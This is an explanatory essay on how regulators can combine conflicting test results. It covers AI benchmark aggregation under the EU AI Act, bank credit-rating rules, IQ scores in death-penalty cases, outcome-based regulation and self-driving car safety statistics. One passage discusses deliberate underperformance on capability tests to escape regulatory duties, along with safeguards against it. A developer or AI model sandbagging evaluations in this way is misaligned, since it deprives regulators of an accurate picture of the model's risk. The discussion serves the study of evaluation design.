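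California makes a developer's own choice binding. A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises a particular evaluation before every release, skipping it breaks the law, so the open requirement partly becomes a requirement to run a test the company chose. This gives the public something definite to enforce, but it also rewards vague promises. A developer that commits to a score of 20 on a specific test takes a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by promising only "appropriate evaluations".

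## The case for combining several tests by a fixed rule

When two evaluations of the same risk conflict, the EU's Code lets the provider decide which one to believe. A legislature can remove that choice by requiring several tests and fixing in advance how to combine their results into one verdict. The rule might use the average, the worst result or a majority.

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Take a model that scores 82, 68 and 64 on three tests of one property, where higher scores are better and the pass mark is 70:

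| Combination rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 71.3 | Pass |
| Best result | 82 | Pass |
| Median (middle result) | 68 | Fail |
| Worst result | 64 | Fail |

With an odd number of tests, a majority rule gives the same result as the median. Here the model passes only one test in three, so it fails.

If the parties could choose the rule after seeing these scores, the company would argue for the average and its critics for the worst result, and both could call their choice normal practice. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on a rule before anyone knows which companies it will help.

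Requiring several tests also lets officials learn from disagreements between them. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4.2, and noise alone would almost never produce the 18-point gap between 82 and 64. An official who sees all three scores can infer that a test is defective or that the tests measure different things, which the 82 alone would give no reason to suspect.

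### The mistakes each rule makes

Suppose one model's true score, meaning its average over endless repetitions, is 67 and another's is 73. The pass mark is again 70, and each test has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the rules make these mistakes:

| Combination rule | Model at 67 wrongly passes | Model at 73 wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 16% | 16% |
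| Average of three | 4% | 4% |
| Median or majority of three | 7% | 7% |
| Best of three | 40% | 0.4% |
| Worst of three | 0.4% | 40% |

The average does best overall when the only problem is noise. The median is slightly less accurate but protects better against a broken test. In the opening example, if the model had scored 77 instead of 82 on the first test, its average would have dropped to 69.7 and it would have failed, but its median would still have been 68.

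The worst-result rule suits dangers where a wrong pass does far more harm than a wrong fail. But when a high score brings extra duties instead of permission, as under a law that regulates any model that scores high on hacking, the cautious choice is to count the best result. The best result may also be more accurate, because a model can easily fail a hacking task when the tester prompts it badly, but it rarely succeeds by accident.

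A worst-result rule also becomes stricter with every test added. If half the models pass each test and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share of models that pass all *k* tests is 1/(*k* + 1), or a quarter with three tests and a tenth with nine. A regulator that adds a test to cover more ground also tightens the law, unless it lowers the pass marks. The Code's "similarly safe or safer" comparison also becomes stricter with each added benchmark, because a new model must satisfy it on every one.

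Averaging scores requires a common scale. If typical models score 80 on the first test and 55 on the other two, a model with 82, 68 and 64 is ordinary on the test it passed and strong on the two it failed. Averaging also lets a good result offset a bad one, which is reasonable for two tests of mathematics but not for a test of hacking and a test of biological weapons.

Majority rule can also leave public buyers without the winner they need. Suppose three tests rank bidders A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two tests put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no bidder beats both of the others.

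### When tests repeat each other's errors

Extra tests help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each test has a standard error of σ and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average of *k* tests is

σ√((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*).

The standard deviation of the average's error shrinks towards zero as tests are added if their errors are independent, but it never falls below 0.71σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A hundred tests correlated this way reduce the error only about as much as two independent ones. The model with a true score of 67 would then pass on the average of three tests 11 percent of the time instead of 4 percent, and even with a thousand tests it would pass about 8 percent of the time.

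AI benchmarks can share errors for many reasons. They may use the same judge model, or their questions may have leaked into the same training data. Desai and colleagues also found signs that a shared format makes benchmarks agree, whatever they are supposed to measure. A regulator would probably learn more from three tests with different formats, question writers and graders than from ten similar ones.

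### A weighted score for the EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities" but doesn't explain how to combine benchmarks to identify them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a formula. The study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has no legal force.

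The proposed basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in many subjects, GPQA-diamond has difficult science questions, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified tests agents on software repairs, and MLE-Bench tests them on machine-learning engineering. Providers would run only part of each of these last two to save money.

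To be included, a benchmark should measure general ability, be public, and require no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's time. It should also still separate the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best three models are within 1 percentage point of the maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already have been saturated in May 2025.

The weights come from principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to find one main dimension of capability. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. If strong models do well on both, the points form a long cloud that rises to the right. The method finds the line along which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that line becomes its overall score. The same calculation works with four or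 six benchmarks.

First, the regulator standardises the scores so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its results are more spread out. If *xᵢ* is a model's score on benchmark *i*, *mᵢ* is the average over all models, *sᵢ* is the spread and *cᵢ* is the weight from the analysis, the overall score is the sum over all benchmarks of

*cᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*) / *sᵢ*.

Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with 33 models and the first four benchmarks. With scores written as fractions, the formula became

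2.60*P* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*H* − 5.25,

where *P* is the score on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *M* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval.

The pass mark is the score of a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give an overall score of 0.99. Any model with at least that score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

Nine of the 33 models reached the mark, including GPT-4o itself. If the reference had been OpenAI's o1-preview, only two would have. The formula ranks the models, but the choice of reference model determines how many companies have extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority. They chose GPT-4o only as an illustration, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

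The statistical method adds little in this example. The four benchmarks have almost equal influence, between 23 and 26 percent each, and a plain average selects the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version with equal weights as an alternative that the public would find easier to understand. Switching to a different kind of rule makes a much bigger difference, as their data show:

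| Rule for classing a model as high-impact | Models that qualify, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Weighted score at least equal to GPT-4o's | 9 |
| Plain average at least equal to GPT-4o's | 9 |
| At least equal to GPT-4o on one benchmark | 16 |
| At least equal to GPT-4o on three benchmarks | 7 |
| At least equal to GPT-4o on all four benchmarks | 5 |

The weighted score can also conflict with the Act's existing threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although its training used more than three times the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. A capability score could help the provider of such a model argue that it is an exception. It could also identify efficient models that the computation threshold misses.

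### How stable is the weighted score?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on which benchmarks and models are included. After they removed any one benchmark, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, so only about 4 percent of pairs of models changed order. With only two benchmarks left, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.88. Removing 20 of the 33 models hardly changed the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.98. The researchers describe these checks as preliminary but consider the method robust enough for practical use.

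Verdicts near the pass mark can be unstable even when the ranking is stable. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have lifted it over the pass mark, a difference well within the benchmark's margin of error. If the regulator used a plain average and dropped MMLU-Pro, both Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini would count as more capable than GPT-4o, the reference model, even though GPT-4o mini is a smaller, cheaper version of it.

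Some of the data are also wrong or doubtful. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The much older and smaller Llama 2 7B has a score of 73.3 percent on the hard mathematics test, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with estimates, which may explain the Llama 2 score. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would need far more rigour. Somebody would also need to check the individual results, because a formula can't detect that a model ran out of tokens.

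Critics of the method object that its components depend on which models and benchmarks go into the analysis. Earlier studies found between one and three dominant factors, and the sets of models and benchmarks change constantly. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this dependence as a limitation and add that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the components.

The choice of benchmarks can affect the weights. Suppose a basket contains two mathematics tests with a correlation of 0.9 and a biology test with a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. The first component gives biology 22 percent of the weight. If the regulator adds a third, similar mathematics test, biology drops to 13 percent, although nobody has decided that it matters less. The method gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the others, but the one that disagrees may cover the ability that most worries the public.

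### Cheaper testing and deliberate failure

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in three steps, with illustrative pass marks. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro is treated as having no high-impact capabilities and needs no more tests. The second step uses GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with pass marks of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass both steps are tested on the remaining benchmarks and receive an overall score.

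This shortcut changes the combination rule, because a poor early result ends the process however good the other results would have been. A model with 64 percent on MMLU-Pro, 70 on GPQA-diamond, 95 on MATH-level-5 and 97 on HumanEval would have a weighted score of 2.81, slightly above o1-preview's, but it would leave after the first step. The proposal also doesn't make clear whether a model leaves at the second step if it misses either mark or only if it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B, with 35.9 and 45.2 percent, would leave under the first reading and continue under the second.

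The shortcut also gives a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties an easy target, since it only has to do badly on one test. Deliberate underperformance is a particular risk here because a low score is the good result. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test, including how many runs to average.
- Providers could not train a model on the test questions, either to raise its score or to lower it. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could reveal violations.
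- If the regulator got a substantially better result with the method the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.
- The regulator could keep some test questions secret.

They also expect reputation to help, because customers may avoid a model with low scores. That risk would deter companies that sell access to their models more than companies that build models for internal use. The rule that the regulator's result prevails is probably the strongest safeguard, but only if the regulator has the staff to repeat the tests.

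Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks, the pass mark and the test procedures every six months. The pass mark would normally rise, so some models would lose their high-impact status as better ones appeared. Frequent updates keep the score meaningful, but a provider could start training a model under one formula and release it under another. The regulator could also use each update to choose a convenient rule after seeing the latest scores. It could limit this risk by announcing each formula before providers submit results under it.

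### Separate triggers for capability and safety

A capability score doesn't measure whether a model is safe. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which regulators would consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies when deciding whether it carries systemic risk. The second trigger could catch a model that is mediocre overall but unusually willing or able to help with a cyberattack.

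Testing would again proceed in stages. Every general-purpose model would take the basket of capability benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to detailed safety tests if they exceeded the capability threshold, raised concerns, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

Vanschoren doesn't say exactly how the two triggers combine, and the choice greatly affects how many models are covered. If each trigger independently catches 10 percent of models, a rule requiring either one covers 19 percent, while a rule requiring both covers 1 percent. His argument that safety tests should catch models of modest ability fits the "either" rule. That rule also prevents a good safety result from offsetting a high capability score, as it could in an average.

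Safety benchmarks are not ready for a precise formula. Vanschoren says that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and that many safety datasets cover only narrow topics or contain unreliable questions written by AI models. He concludes that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" for a full picture of a model's risks and recommends expert attacks alongside benchmarks. His proposal therefore uses fixed rules mainly to decide which models need closer examination.

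### What banks do when credit ratings differ

Banking law has used a combination rule for conflicting assessments for years. Banks must fund part of each loan with their own capital, and riskier loans require more. Many countries let banks measure the risk with ratings from agencies such as Moody's and S&P, which often disagree. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules for banks, converts each rating into a risk weight and then applies a fixed rule:

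- With one rating, the bank uses it.
- With two that give different risk weights, the bank uses the higher weight, and so the worse rating.
- With three or more, the bank takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of them, which amounts to the second-best rating.

Suppose three agencies' ratings of a €10 million loan give risk weights of 20, 50 and 100 percent. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount, it would need €160,000, €400,000 or €800,000, depending on the rating used. Under the rule, it would need the middle figure, €400,000. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* made the same rule binding on banks in the EU.

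Under this rule, a generous agency can't lower the requirement alone once a loan has two ratings. But the rule becomes more lenient as the number of ratings grows. In the earlier example of a model with a true score of 67 and a pass mark of 70, the rule would wrongly pass the model 2.5 percent of the time with two tests, 7 percent with three and 18 percent with five. A regulator that copied the rule for AI would need to fix the number of tests.

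The rule also creates an incentive to get a third rating, because if a loan already has two different ratings, a third can lower the risk weight but never raise it. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, found this kind of motive in the US corporate bond market. Extra ratings mattered mainly for regulatory purposes, such as when the first two agencies disagreed on whether a bond was investment grade or junk, and added little information about default risk.

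Banking rules therefore restrict which ratings a bank can use as well as how it combines them. The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings and requires them to use their chosen agencies consistently. The European Banking Authority explains that a bank in the EU may decide which agencies to nominate, if any, but can't then disregard a nominated agency's ratings. An AI law could similarly require a provider to register its tests in advance and count every result.

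These measures don't stop the agencies from becoming more generous. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Top-rated portions rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The agencies appear to have relaxed their judgements to match their competitors, because if issuers had only been hiding bad ratings, the portions with two top ratings should have defaulted less often. The two ratings therefore shared the same error, and no rule for combining them could have removed it.

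Even so, supervisors can compare ratings with actual defaults, an advantage that AI safety scores lack. Under the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) guidelines, supervisors check what share of borrowers in each grade default within three years. The long-run reference figure is 0.10 percent for the top grades, 1 percent for BBB and 20 percent for B. If an agency's recent default rate for BBB exceeds 3 percent, the supervisor can give that agency's BBB ratings a higher risk weight. This puts different agencies' grades on a common scale before anybody combines them. No comparable record exists for most AI harms, so a regulator can't know whether a score of 70 on one safety test means the same risk as 70 on another.

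The United States gave up this use of ratings after the financial crisis, when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge creditworthiness. In their 2013 capital rules, US bank regulators gave nearly all corporate loans a risk weight of 100 percent, so a loan to a strong company required as much capital as a loan to a weak one. This removed the incentive to seek generous ratings, but it also discarded information about risk.

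### Several IQ scores in death-penalty cases

US courts face conflicting test results in death penalty cases, where the result can decide whether a person lives. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, but left the details to the states. Many states define the disability partly by an IQ of about 70 or below and partly by how well the person copes with daily life.

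Florida required a prisoner to have an IQ score of 70 or below before presenting any further evidence of intellectual disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four. Freddie Lee Hall had a score of 71, and the majority held that a score is a range, in this case from 66 to 76 with 95 percent confidence. A prisoner whose range includes 70 must be allowed to present other evidence.

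Hall had taken nine tests in 40 years, and the seven that the state court admitted gave scores between 71 and 80. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Florida already dealt with error by letting prisoners take several tests. The majority answered that analysing several scores together is "a complicated endeavor" and that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, could repeatedly produce similar wrong scores. Such correlated errors limit how much confidence seven similar scores can give.

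The court took up multiple scores directly in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for murder. Smith had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, and under Alabama law he had to show an IQ of 70 or below. Before the hearing in December 2025, the legal journalist Amy Howe described Alabama's argument that the lower court had focused too much on individual results and too little on their cumulative effect. The possible rules give these results:

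| Method | Smith's result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range around his lowest score | 69 | Yes |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Highest score | 78 | No |

Alabama also suggested a composite score, which is harder to calculate. It takes into account that scoring low on five tests is rarer than scoring low on one, so the composite is further from the population average of 100 than the plain average is. If every pair of *k* tests has a correlation of *r*, the composite is

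100 + (sum of each score's difference from 100) / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*).

Smith's differences add up to −127. With a correlation of 0.9, his composite would be 73.5, and with 0.8 it would be 72.3. It would fall under 70 if the correlation were below about 0.65, which would be low for IQ tests. So even a mathematically rigorous rule needs an input that experts may dispute, and here that input could change the outcome.

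The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) on May 21 without answering the question. The lower court's decision in Smith's favour stood, which effectively spared him from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026). The lower court had called his scores a "close case" and relied partly on evidence about his daily functioning.

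The separate opinions give good arguments on both sides. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that all parties agreed that the Constitution requires no single formula. None of the expert witnesses, including Alabama's own, had combined Smith's scores by any of the methods the state now proposed. She also saw little demand for a rule, since Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases from 12 years with multiple scores. Kaplow's economic argument against precise rules for rare cases supports her view.

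Justice Alito replied in dissent that without clear rules a prisoner's life depends on which expert the judge believes. He accepted a composite score, a median where the ranges overlap, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He rejected any rule based only on the lowest score, because it would treat a person with a single 71 as possibly disabled even if ten other scores were from 90 to 100 and one was in the 80s.

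But Alito would have let courts use any reasonable method. A judge could then choose a method after seeing the scores, which a fixed rule is supposed to prevent. A state legislature could solve this by choosing one method in advance, although *Hall* would still require it to allow for measurement error.

The two justices also disagreed about which scores deserve more trust. Alito cited research suggesting that higher scores are more accurate, because tiredness, illness or lack of effort can lower a result and little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that when a group of scores falls near 70, the true score may be even lower. Designers of AI rules face a similar question, because bad prompting and deliberate underperformance lower a model's score, while leaked test questions raise it. The right rule depends on which problem is more common.

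### When the tests define the property differently

Averaging reduces noise, but it can't settle what a word such as "bias" should mean. Guey and colleagues report gender bias scores for GPT-5.2 of 0.00 on BBQ, 0.11 on WinoBias and −0.62 on the hiring exercise. The average is −0.17, so the model passes under the invented law, which allows scores of up to 0.20 in either direction. The strong lean towards women in hiring is partly offset because the other two tests show little bias or a slight lean the other way, but how the model reads pronouns doesn't reduce the harm to a man who loses a job because of the hiring bias.

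Averaging the size of each bias, regardless of direction, would give 0.24, which is a fail. Mistral Large, with scores of 0.01, 0.83 and 0.00, would fail on either kind of average but pass on the median. These calculations are all correct, and repeating the tests wouldn't make one verdict more accurate than the others.

Principal component analysis can make matters worse, because it finds how models differ, which isn't necessarily how the public wants them to improve. Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are negatively correlated, so an analysis of one of each would give them weights with opposite signs. The resulting "safety score" would either rise when a model refuses harmless requests or fall when it refuses harmful ones.

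For properties like these, separate pass marks are usually better than a combined score. China's paired refusal tests already work this way, and each covers a duty the public cares about. However, separate marks don't reduce error, and they don't help if two definitions can't both be met. Combined star ratings for cars involve a similar choice about which weaknesses good results elsewhere can offset.

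A legislature can also specify in the rule what happens when tests disagree. If three tests of the same property each have a standard error of 3 points, noise alone would put more than about 10 points between the highest and lowest scores only one time in twenty. The law could use the average when the gap is smaller and require an investigation when it is larger. A model scoring 82, 68 and 64 would therefore be investigated instead of passing or failing automatically. If the regulator found a defective test, it would drop that test and recalculate. If the tests turned out to measure different properties, the regulator would have to set a pass mark for each or ask the legislature which property it meant.

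## The case for regulating outcomes instead of test results

A legislature that doesn't trust any single benchmark, or any way of combining several, could ignore the scores and judge AI systems by what happens when people use them. A company that sold a hiring tool would then break the law if the tool kept turning away qualified women, whatever it had scored on bias benchmarks such as BBQ or WinoBias. The company would gain no legal advantage by training its model to do well on a benchmark, and nobody would have to decide which benchmark was right.

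Regulating outcomes can work quickly when the outcomes are common. Suppose a tool recommends 10 percent of male applicants and 8 percent of equally qualified women. With records of about 3,200 applicants of each sex, a regulator would have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A large employer can receive that many applications within weeks. Harms that are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace are much harder to regulate this way. Some rules called outcome-based also still depend on a test.

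### What "outcome-based" can mean

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the required outcome and leaves the method to the company. For example, a railway might have to keep plants at least three feet from the track but could choose how to do it.

How well a performance standard works depends largely on how officials check the result. A monitor in a smokestack measures the pollution that leaves a factory, while a computer simulation only predicts how a nuclear plant would behave in an accident. An AI benchmark is also a prediction. A law that set a maximum score on WinoBias would be a performance standard, but it would have all the problems of a named test.

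The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates such standards from commands that address the final harm directly. These commands include general duties, such as US employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and liability for damage, such as an oil company's liability for a spill. A regulator can enforce a general duty without waiting for a victim to sue, while liability compensates the victim only after the harm.

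| Type of rule | Example for a hiring tool | What decides whether the company complied |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard checked by a test | The tool must score within 0.20 of zero on WinoBias | The score before sale |
| Duty judged by results in use | The tool must recommend equally qualified men and women at similar rates | Records of real applications |
| Liability after harm | The company must compensate applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected | A court's findings about what happened |
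| Management-based rule | The company must look for bias, reduce it and document its work | The company's plans and records |

The outcome is decisive only under duties judged by results in use and under liability after harm. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, describes management-based rules, which require an organisation to plan how to achieve a public goal but let it choose the means. Much of the EU's Code works like this.

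In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that management-based rules suit AI better than fixed limits on its design or results. General-purpose models have so many uses that the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow uses such as an AI braking system, which they would still expect to pass the ordinary test for brakes. They report that mandatory planning has reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness in other industries.

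A company can have a plan and still produce bad results. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a US beef plant that operated under a management-based food safety rule and had repeated problems from January 2001. Inspectors failed to act, and in the summer of 2002 the owner recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*. An outcome-based duty would at least have made the contaminated meat itself a breach.

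### Why a test may not predict what happens in use

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on test scores by comparing AI benchmarks with crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know how speed, acceleration and the car's construction affect the result. No comparable theory links an AI model's answers on a benchmark to its answers after release. A model may also have learned a shortcut that works on the benchmark's questions and nowhere else. Passing a benchmark can therefore give false assurance, and regulators cannot reliably calculate the remaining risk.

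Stanovsky's team showed how fragile the scores are using 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark drawn from government regulations and company policies. They produced 20 versions of each request, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. Eleven small and medium-sized models gave 35,200 answers, which another model graded. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

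The wording did matter, as it did for BBQ. In the median case, 24 percent of the comparisons between versions were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. A spread of 5 points isn't enough to show an effect, because it could be mostly noise. If a model's response to a tenth of the requests were decided by a coin flip, the scores from 20 runs would typically spread over nearly 5 points.

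However, the experiment compares two test conditions rather than a test with real use. A regulator could deal with much of the problem by requiring tests with many wordings and counting the worst score. Predictions also don't always need a causal theory. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of how it works, because trials had shown that it helped patients. Testing an AI model on a random sample of real requests supports a similar inference, as long as future requests resemble the sample. That often isn't true in AI safety, because attackers search for requests that the testers missed.

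Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses of AI instead of models, and sorting those uses into two tiers. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, legal decisions and self-driving vehicles, would need a human expert to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, generating images and recommending content, would need clear warnings, like the labels on hazardous household products. Officials could sort uses into tiers without following every change in the technology.

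The proposal is simple enough to adopt quickly, but two cases that Coglianese and Crum describe show where it is weak. A London coroner found that social media had contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl, who had seen posts about self-harm recommended by algorithms. Content recommendation is in the lower tier, and a warning label would probably not have protected her. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. The car had the human oversight that the upper tier requires, but the supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone.

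The proposal uses audits to make outcomes count. Auditors would still need to define a bad outcome and have a way to measure it. For medical systems, they could count missed cancers, false alarms or deaths within five years, and each measure might rank a different system first. Measuring results in use removes the gap between test results and real-world performance, but it doesn't settle what the law should measure.

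### Using outcomes to correct the tests

Outcomes can also serve as a check on tests. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco see the central problem as developers and their models adapting to whatever evaluators measure. A better benchmark restores accuracy only until developers adapt to it too. The paper therefore proposes regulating the measuring systems as well as the models.

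One proposal would have an oversight body check regularly whether each metric still tracks the risk it was meant to track. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models with nearly the same scores, test questions in the training data, and benchmark gains that bring no improvement in real use. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless it was revalidated, and several evaluators with different incentives would do the work.

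Their example of an unchecked instrument is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by just over two microns. The mirror had passed its tests on the ground because the testing equipment was badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. The error was discovered only when the telescope sent back blurred pictures. In AI regulation, evidence from use would similarly reveal problems that the tests had missed.

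A regulator might find such evidence hard to interpret. Suppose it has safety scores and incident rates for 20 models, and the correlation between them is −0.6, so models with better scores tend to cause fewer incidents. Two years later, it finds a correlation of −0.1 among 20 new models. With so few models, the difference isn't statistically significant, so the regulator can't be confident that the test has stopped working.

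Evidence about AI systems after release is also scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring of AI systems in use was underdeveloped and lacked proven methods and even common terms. They add that monitoring can become less reliable over time, as benchmarks do. If a law relies on complaint counts, for example, a company can lower them by making it harder to complain. They acknowledge that no institution can yet do the job they describe, so for now their proposal supports expiry dates and data collection more strongly than it supports abandoning tests.

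### Great Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to assess vehicles before release and also imposes duties that depend on results. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling it or watching the road to intervene. The assessment applies to particular places and conditions, so a car could qualify for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets in snow.

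The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, but it doesn't specify a test or a figure. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

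The outcome-based duties begin after authorisation. Every authorised vehicle must have one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for keeping it safe and legal. If the vehicle commits a traffic offence, the government can order the company to prevent similar offences, fine it, make it compensate other road users, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government can use these powers however well the vehicle did in its tests. It must also monitor the performance of all authorised vehicles and publish a report every year.

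Traffic offences are a sensible trigger for regulatory action because they are much more common than deaths. A regulator that sees a car run red lights can act before anybody dies. But an offence is only a sign of danger. A car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room may be driving well even if it is breaking the law.

Officials would look mainly at a vehicle's behaviour to decide whether it is safe enough to authorise. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around pedestrians. Evidence could come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Government driving examiners and vehicle engineers have already adapted their assessments of human drivers for automated ones.

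The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision rates differ between types of road. Problems at some police forces have also made local collision records unreliable. Above all, officials need to decide before the vehicle is on the road, and collision figures arrive too late for that.

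The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be, collectively, as safe as those drivers. Stanovsky's team distrust this kind of prediction from a test to an outcome. It may be a better prediction than those based on most AI benchmarks, because examiners can watch the vehicle do the job it will do in use. But examiners learned by testing people, and a computer that handles a roundabout well may not recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, even though a person with the same skill probably would.

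Whether a self-driving car counts as safe enough can also depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 percent of all miles but cause 40 percent of serious crashes. The remaining drivers then have a crash rate of 0.6/0.9, or about 67 percent of the average. A self-driving car with a rate 20 percent below the average would make the roads safer, which is one of the Act's two aims, but it would miss the other aim because it would be less safe than a careful human. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because vehicles might not reach it.

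None of this has been tried yet. The Act's main provisions on authorisation were not in force in June 2026, and the government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation closed on September 9 and that the final statement should reach Parliament in 2027. The full framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that tracks parliamentary business. *Watch out London! Self-driving Ubers are on the loose* (Katsianis, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began offering self-driving rides in London in September, but with human safety monitors in the cars.

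### How many miles show that a car is safe

The department's worry about small trials has a simple mathematical basis. If a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash on each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest death rate that is still plausible after *n* clear miles, at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent. When *p* is small, the solution is approximately

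*p* = 3/*n*.

The research organisation RAND applied this to self-driving cars in 2016. The death rate on US roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years. Each death adds to the distance:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
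|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

Most good fleets would also fail a law that required 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, showing that a fleet matches them would take 550 million miles without a death.

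By January 2025, the US robotaxi company Waymo had logged 56.7 million miles with no human driver, according to the Department for Transport. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, a death rate as high as 5.3 per 100 million miles would still be plausible, almost five times the rate for human drivers. Ten times the distance would be enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers' only if there had been no more than one death.

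Researchers can compare rates of less severe crashes sooner because these crashes happen more often. In Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over those 56.7 million miles. A study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Waymo supplied the data on its cars for both studies. Together, these large differences are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers where they operate.

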